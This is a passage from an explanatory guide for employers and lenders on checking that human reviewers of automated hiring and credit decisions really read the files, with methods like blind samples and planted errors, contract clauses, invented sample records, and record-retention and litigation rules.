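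Sampling measures the problem but leaves the other applicants without a review. In the example, the second reviewers would probably have advanced about 220 of the 2,800 reds they never saw. If the jobs are still open, the employer should at least contact the 16 and review more red files. Otherwise, its records will be good evidence that it rejected people its own recruiters wanted to interview.

Lenders will find a blind review harder to arrange because the credit report an underwriter needs may contain a score. A lender can remove that score from the underwriter's copy, or hide only its own model's output and accept a less independent result.

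### Planted errors

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On this view, opening files and writing notes matter only if they help reviewers stop mistakes. A buyer can test this directly by giving reviewers some outputs it knows are wrong and checking whether they catch the errors.

Detection rate = planted errors that reviewers corrected ÷ planted errors

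False-alarm rate = correct outputs that reviewers changed ÷ correct outputs that they reviewed

The EDPS describes software that airports use to test baggage screeners. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted each one. The Dutch authority recommends a similar exercise for automated decisions, which it calls "mystery shopping". The ICO uses the same name for what seems to be a different test, in which reviewers receive misleading information after they disagree with the software. That would show whether they stick to a correct judgment under pressure.

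Suppose the invented employer plants 40 strong applications with red labels. Its recruiters open 3% of red-labelled applications, so they will probably open only one of the 40. The detection rate will be close to zero even if they are excellent judges of CVs. The employer should report how many planted files the recruiters opened and, separately, how many of those they corrected. It can then distinguish recruiters who never open the file, and need more time or a different screen, from those who read a strong CV and still reject the applicant, probably because they are following the score.

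*Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs that contained wrong figures. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the error, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. The experiment did not test how people search when errors are rare, so it doesn't predict how many mistakes a recruiter would catch. But it suggests that a log of which documents a reviewer consulted is more useful than a log of clicks on "approve".

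The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a recruiter who advances every candidate rated red will catch every planted error. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, raising reviewers' false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no change in their skill. More false alarms may be acceptable in hiring if each one leads only to a short phone call, but a lender that approves a bad loan loses much more.

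Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. People become less watchful when mistakes are rare, so a queue with one planted error in every 20 files may keep them unusually alert. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, too. A recruiter who notices that a nurse with a red label has a valid licence might still miss that the tool marks down everyone with a career break.

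The EDPS checklist says that organizations should introduce such anomalies only when doing so does not affect individuals. An invented applicant must not take a real person's interview slot, and the employer must remove the test files before calculating hiring statistics. A lender should use copies of old applications, since a fictional borrower could trigger a real credit check.

### Objections to the measures

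Vendors can fairly say that an accurate tool also produces few overrides. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes too far when it says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and a recruiter reads 50 files, there is a 60% chance that none contains an error.

The paper recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, which indicates how many overrides to expect. In the invented example, the second reviewers disagreed with 8% of red labels, so recruiters who opened 90 reds should have advanced about seven people. They advanced six, which is close to the expected number. If the 90 were typical reds, the chance of advancing none by luck would have been less than one in a thousand. The vendor's accuracy figure is a poor substitute for the blind sample,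 because the vendor may have measured it on other employers' applicants.

A log can show that a reviewer opened a file, but it can't prove that they read it. Since a reviewer usually has to open a file to read it, an unopened file is good evidence that no one did. The 2,910 unopened reds therefore remain a problem for the employer even if its recruiters studied the other 90 closely. For the opened files, the employer can combine several kinds of evidence. A recruiter who scrolled through the CV for three minutes, wrote down a fact that appears only on its second page and corrected most of the planted errors was very probably reading.

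Managers who set targets for these measures will get misleading results. If recruiters must override 5% of reds, the easiest way to comply is to advance 150 of the 3,000 without opening any of them. Requiring a minimum time per file encourages people to leave files open without reading them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

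An employer can therefore track the override rate without setting a target for it. It can also have second reviewers read a sample of the overridden files without telling them the outcomes. If the reviewers would advance most of the overridden red files but only 8% of red files in general, the overrides were probably sincere. If they would advance about 8% of both, the recruiters' choices were no better than random. Recruiters can't easily fake a good result because they don't know which files the second reviewers will see.

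The hardest objection to answer is that a review log monitors workers. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, and describes how this happened in Poland's public employment services. Software there sorted job seekers into categories, and staff could correct the result but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

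The Polish staff had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the system. A fairer log records both agreement and disagreement, and the employer asks reviewers to explain a sample of each. The employer should also not use the log in decisions about pay and speed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers have real authority only if overriding the system carries "no career cost under a throughput metric". For most purposes, the employer needs only team totals.

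The ICO advises flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the automated decision, which requires figures for each person, not just totals. An employer can limit who sees those figures and tell staff in advance how it will use them. If it finds a recruiter who rejected 800 people without opening a file, it should first check how many applications that recruiter had to handle and how many hours they had to do it.

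## Steps a buyer can take to record real review

Buyers can measure human review only if their software keeps the right records. They have the most power to require this before they sign a contract.

### Before buying

The buyer should list every way the software can lead to an applicant's rejection. A sales demonstration may well show a strong candidate reaching an interview, so the buyer should ask for a test account and submit weak applications.

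| Path to rejection | What to try | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout answer | Give a disqualifying answer | The rule, who wrote it and when it took effect |
| Low score | Submit a weak CV with automatic rejection on, then off | The score, the threshold, and the person or rule that acted |
| Fraud flag | Submit the same CV under two names | The reason, and whether a recruiter can still find the applicant |
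| Bulk rejection | Reject 20 unopened applications together | 20 entries that show no opened file |
| Job filled | Close the job while applicants are waiting | Each applicant's final status and whether anyone opened the file |
| Silence | Leave one application untouched | A report that lists unopened files |

A lender's list would include automatic-denial factors, low scores, incomplete applications, and offers on worse terms than the applicant requested.

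Beside each path, the buyer writes down who or what rejects the applicant, then compares the list with the vendor's description. The statement "Our AI does not reject candidates" may be true of the score even if the fraud flag does reject them. The buyer should settle any mismatch with the vendor in writing, because the vendor's description will probably end up in the buyer's own notice to applicants.

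Sharma points out that a bias audit compares results across a population and may not explain what happened to one applicant. Vendors may still offer one as proof that their records are good enough. A buyer can test the records better by scoring an invented applicant, changing the weights, and asking the vendor a week later to show the original score and the settings that produced it. A vendor that can't do this for an invented applicant probably can't do it for a real one two years later.

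### In the contract

Sharma recommends attaching an "evidence schedule" to the contract, listing which party creates, controls, keeps and produces each type of record. It would cover software versions, the events in each decision, validation tests, legal holds, human review, retention and audit rights.

Some of this should take the vendor little extra work, because Colorado's statute requires vendors of covered software to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, starting January 1, 2027. Vendors must also notify buyers of material updates "within a reasonable time", and can do so through public release notes if they alert each buyer directly.

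A buyer's lawyer could adapt these three clauses:

> **Records.** For each application, Vendor will log the software version, Customer's settings, every score or label, each time the file is opened, and each decision with the user or rule that made it. Each entry will show the time and time zone. Customer may export the logs in a usable format during this agreement and for 90 days after it ends. Vendor will keep them for four years after the decision and will not delete them before giving Customer a copy.

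> **Changes.** Vendor will give Customer 30 days' written notice of any change likely to affect scores, rankings or rejections. Vendor will not switch on a feature that can reject or hide applicants without Customer's written consent. Customer may suspend any such feature without penalty.

> **Claims.** Customer has the legal right to obtain its applicants' records, scores and logs on demand. Vendor will stop deleting relevant records within two business days of Customer's notice of a claim or investigation. Vendor will deliver a copy within ten business days and make available a person who can explain the records under oath.

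The claims clause addresses the problem in *Mobley*, where the court held that Workday did not control its customers' data. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), that ruling "turned almost entirely on contractual language". The law firm advises employers to negotiate rights to their own scoring data and any bias test results. A buyer with those rights will find it harder to argue in court that only the vendor can get the records, but this is a small loss because applicants can subpoena the employer anyway.

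Vendors will probably resist giving the 30 days' notice for urgent security fixes, and an exception for those seems fair. The right to suspend a feature matters more, because a buyer that finds a fault shouldn't have to keep rejecting people until the notice period ends.

### At setup

The most direct control is to disable the reject button until the reviewer has opened the file. If the product has no such setting, the employer can remove recruiters' permission to reject applicants in bulk. It can make exceptions for applicants who withdraw and for simple knockout rules.

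Requiring a manager to open the file prevents mistakes that come from never looking at it, but the manager can still wrongly follow the score with the file open. None of the hiring experiments described earlier tested this requirement.

Where practical, the software should also hide the score until the reviewer has chosen "advance", "reject" or "unsure", then show it before the reviewer makes a final decision. The log will then include an opinion that the score could not have influenced. As in a blind sample, the queue must mix strong and weak applications, so the employer can no longer read the best-rated applicants first. Research on anchoring suggests that delaying the score would help, but those experiments did not test this. Hiding the score permanently could do harm, since recruiters in the micro1 experiment chose better finalists with the software's report than without it.

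Neither setting will help if the reviewers don't have enough hours:

Hours needed = applications × minutes for a competent reading ÷ 60

The hypothetical employer in the previous section received 5,000 applications and had 120 hours of recruiters' time. Reading every application for three minutes would take 250 hours, or 12.5 working days for four recruiters who each read for five hours a day. The employer can schedule the other 130 hours, attract fewer applications with a more precise advertisement, or stop claiming that a person reviews every application.

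### Real review or declared automation

An employer that doesn't have enough staff time for review can openly let the software make some of the decisions. Suppose, as a guess, that 5% of the people the software rejects ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes.

| Approach | Reading before the decision | Reviews on request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters read all 5,000 applications | 250 hours | None under this rule | 250 hours |
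| Recruiters read the 2,000 greens and ambers, and software rejects the 3,000 reds | 100 hours | 150 requests, 50 hours | 150 hours |
| Software decides every case and rejects 4,900 | None | 245 requests, about 82 hours | About 82 hours |

The mixed approach saves time until about 450 of the applicants rated red, or 15%, ask for a review. The totals leave out the time needed to explain decisions, which could be considerable. The ICO's draft guidance requires information about the particular decision, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. The employer should include the contributing factors, whether it used profiling, and whether another company's data influenced the result. Applicants must also be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a person look at it again. An employer can't replace that right with spot checks, because the applicant decides whether to use it.

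Declaring the decision automated has different consequences elsewhere. An EU buyer still needs one of the GDPR's three grounds for automating it. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a California business covered by the privacy rules must, from January 2027, notify people before using the software, let them opt out (with three narrow exceptions), and give them access to information about its use. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* warns that nominal review won't exempt a business from these duties. The choice matters less in Colorado, where human involvement doesn't remove the duty to send notices, and for US lenders, who can already use software to refuse loans.

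Real review is usually better for the applicant than declared automation, because the applicant doesn't have to ask for it. But declared automation is better than nominal review, because the applicant at least learns what happened and can challenge it. An employer can also choose separately for each job, and promise to read every application only for jobs where it has enough staff to do so.

### Two sample records

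These records are invented. In the first, the recruiter agrees with the software, as reviewers often will.

| Job applicant | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | W-2291, warehouse shift supervisor, received October 1, 2026 |
| Software | Version 4.2; weights last changed September 20 by user 08 |
| Output | Red: "few matching skills" |
| Reviewer | Recruiter 17, trained in August, may advance or reject anyone |
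| Evidence opened | CV and cover letter, October 5, 10:22:05 a.m. Pacific; 3 min 50 s of activity |
| Opinion before the score | Reject, 10:26:10 |
| Score shown | 10:26:15 |
| Final decision | Reject, 10:27:02 |
| Reason | "Needs a current forklift certificate. CV says it expired in 2025; letter says no renewal booked." |
| Notice sent | October 8 |
| Later check | Second recruiter, without the score, also rejected on November 2 |

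The software can fill in almost everything except the opinion, the decision and the reason. Typing a reason takes perhaps 30 seconds, or about 42 hours for 5,000 applications. An employer that can't spare the time could ask for reasons on a random sample, as long as the recruiter learns that a file is in the sample only after deciding on it.

The borrower's record has to support the lender's notice as well. Here, the score fell in the gray band, so an underwriter decided.

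| Borrower | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | C-8830, car loan of $18,000 over 48 months at 6% |
| Software | Credit model 7.1; policy rules dated August 1, 2026 |
| Output | Refer to underwriter; main negative factor: card balances close to their limits |
| Reviewer | Underwriter 04, may approve, refuse or make a smaller offer |
| Evidence opened | Application, three payslips, credit report with the score removed; 14 min of activity |
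| Opinion before the model's score | Refuse at this amount |
| Findings | Stated monthly income $5,200; payslips average $4,150. Debt payments of $1,350 plus $423 for this loan are 42.7% of documented income; limit 40% |
| Final decision | Refuse, October 14, 2026, 2:41 p.m. Eastern |
| Reasons sent | Excessive obligations in relation to income; card balances too high compared with limits |

Anyone with the payslips can check the calculation. The payments were 34.1% of the stated income, which is within the lender's limit, so the record also shows what the underwriter added. The notice gives one reason from the underwriter's work and one from the score, as a gray-band refusal requires.

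### In operation

Each month, one named manager should receive a report containing the measures from the previous section for every label or outcome, along with the results of a blind sample. The manager needs enough authority to act on problems in the report by adding staff, pausing a feature or changing the notice to applicants.

Suppose an employer states in its notice that a recruiter reviews every application, but according to its log, recruiters opened only 3% of the applications the software marked red. The employer should correct the notice immediately, even if it plans to hire more recruiters, because applicants are relying on the notice now. It should also consider offering a review to people it has already rejected under the false notice, because changing the notice to match a bad practice does nothing for them.

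A software update can create a new way for applicants to be rejected, so the buyer should repeat the test-account exercise after each material change. In California, the buyer's response to the results may matter in court. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) quotes the state's employment rules, which make anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. The relevant factors include the quality and recency of the tests and "the response to the results".

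### How long to keep the records

| Rule | Minimum period | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal hiring rule | 1 year | When the employer makes the record or takes the action, whichever is later |
| California employment rules | 4 years | The same |
| Colorado SB 26-189, hiring and lending | 3 years | Date of the decision |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | 25 months | When the lender notifies the applicant |
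| Regulation B, business credit | Usually 12 months | When the lender notifies the applicant |

The federal retention period for hiring records comes from *§ 1602.14 Preservation of records made or kept* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. *AI and Employee Data* (2026) gives the starting point for California's four-year period. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that the period covers automated-decision data. Data Protection Report explains that this means the system's inputs, its outputs, and the data used to customize it for a particular employer. A changed weight would therefore seem to count. According to Sharma, California also requires the vendor to keep relevant records for four years after the employer last used the system.

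For business credit, the CFPB lets a lender keep records for only 60 days if the applicant had revenue above $1 million in the previous fiscal year. The lender must keep them longer if the applicant asks in writing within that time for the reasons for its decision or for the lender to keep the records. Lenders covered by the bureau's rules on small business lending data must keep evidence of compliance with them for at least three years.

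Colorado's retention period is 11 months longer than the 25-month period for consumer credit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* notes that the new law dropped the old one's exemptions for banks and credit unions. A bank that deletes everything after 25 months could therefore lose records it still needs in Colorado.

These rules may not cover every line of a review log. Regulation B covers recorded information "used in evaluating the application", which fits an underwriter's calculation better than the time a file was opened. California's rule on employment records is broad enough that an employer should assume it includes the log. The simplest policy for a US buyer in several states is to keep the whole record for four years and then delete it, unless a claim is pending. UK and EU law set no single retention period but forbid keeping personal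 data longer than necessary, so a buyer there should write down why it chose its period.

### When a claim arrives

When a buyer learns of a charge, investigation or lawsuit, it must stop routine deletion of the relevant records, including at the vendor. Under the eCFR text, an employer facing a federal discrimination charge must keep all relevant personnel records until the case ends. These include the application forms and test papers of everyone else who sought the same job, so saving only the complainant's file is not enough. A lender that knows it is under investigation, or has been served with a lawsuit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, must also keep its records until the matter is over.

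The buyer should export the log and settings the same day and send the vendor written notice. Reviewers must not add to old entries. If they remember something, they can write a new, dated statement, which a court will treat as a later recollection.

The duty to preserve records can begin before a formal complaint. IAALS's *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016) quotes the federal rule, which covers electronic information that a party should have preserved "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation". A letter from an applicant's lawyer should therefore be enough to stop the deletions. If a party loses such information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and it can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

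### The argument against keeping logs

Some lawyers may advise a buyer to record as little as possible. Their argument might run like this:

1. An applicant who sues can obtain the logs.
2. The logs will show unopened files and hurried decisions.
3. Without logs, the applicant would struggle to prove that nobody read the application.
4. The buyer can defend itself with its written policy and its recruiters' testimony.
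5. So the buyer should record no more than the law requires.

The first premise is mostly right, because legal privilege protects less than buyers may hope. In *Mobley*, privilege covered bias tests that Workday's lawyers had put together to give legal advice. A log that the business would keep anyway does not become privileged just because a lawyer receives a copy.

Lenders have an additional privilege for voluntary self-tests. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, it can protect the results of sending fictitious borrowers through the process. But the lender must have designed the test specifically to check its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so a test of whether underwriters are paying attention would not qualify. The privilege does not cover loan files, loan committee minutes or statistics drawn from loan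 files, so it probably does not cover a blind second reading of old applications either.

The lender must also correct any likely violation that the test reveals. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them as a defense. The privilege doesn't apply to a suit brought only under state law.

Whether the second premise is true depends on the buyer. The log will show whether recruiters read the files. If they don't, it will count against the buyer and make it harder for managers to say they didn't know. In Colorado, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation when the attorney general considers a fix possible, but Goodwin notes that the state can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. A buyer that collects bad figures and ignores them may therefore be worse off than one that never collected any.

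The third premise is partly right. The federal hiring rule covers records that an employer has "made or kept", so it doesn't require anyone to create a log. But an applicant doesn't need a log as evidence if 2,000 rejections share a time stamp, or if a timesheet shows 120 hours for 5,000 applications. Without a log, the employer would still face that evidence and would have no record of the files its recruiters did read.

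The fourth premise is the weakest. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it described its reviewers' procedure without proving what they had done. In the US case *Talavera v. Shah* (D.C. Circuit, 2011), a federal official interviewed several candidates for promotion, chose a man, and destroyed the interview notes about two months later, although regulations required the agency to keep them. The agency said the man had interviewed better. The court held that a jury could infer the notes would have helped the woman who was passed over, and it revived her discrimination claim over that promotion. She also had other evidence, including a senior manager's remarks about the official's attitude to women.

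In *Elliott v. Acosta*, published by Counsel Stack, a Labor Department employee challenged three promotion decisions. The judge ruled for the department without a trial on two of them. The third claim survived, even though the department had a plausible explanation, because it had improperly destroyed interview notes related to its reasons.

Both cases show that testimony may not be enough when a decision depends on what an interviewer thought at the time. They don't prove that a buyer needs a detailed log, because the records in both were destroyed rather than never created, and the rule on lost electronic data is more lenient toward carelessness. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, also warns that failing to keep data on adverse impact may let a plaintiff or agency infer such an impact from the missing data.

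The argument against recording reviews works best for a buyer whose reviews are nominal and that intends to keep them that way. Such a buyer might even escape notice, because Colorado's legislature budgeted for an extra 0.4 of a full-time post to implement its new law in 2026–27. A buyer that does review applications would be giving up its best evidence. That evidence may now matter more for lenders, since National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) expects the end of disparate impact under Regulation B to shift attention towards how lenders make and document decisions.

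### What a small buyer can do

California's employment regulations apply to employers with as few as five employees, as long as at least one is in the state, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. Windes' *AI in Hiring* adds that the employer is responsible for a discriminatory result even when a vendor or staffing agency runs the tool.

Real review is much easier for small employers and lenders. Reading 300 applications at three minutes each takes 15 hours. A small employer can switch off rejection by score and have someone read every application. It can save a screenshot whenever it changes a setting, and export the records each month instead of relying on the vendor's storage. If the product has no log, a spreadsheet with the reviewer, date, decision and one fact from the file is enough. A small lender can have its underwriter fill in the borrower's record by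 hand.

A small buyer probably can't negotiate the three clauses, so it should compare vendors' standard terms and choose a vendor that lets it export scores and logs. Planting errors to test reviewers takes more effort than it is worth for a buyer this size. A colleague could read 20 rejected applications without seeing the scores, but this is only a rough check. Even if the colleague finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%.

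The contract clauses, forced opening and delayed scores are sensible precautions, but little or no direct evidence supports them, and a small buyer can leave them until later. Comparing the hours of work with the hours available doesn't require experimental evidence. A buyer with 15 hours of work and two hours to do it in can't review every application, whatever software it buys.
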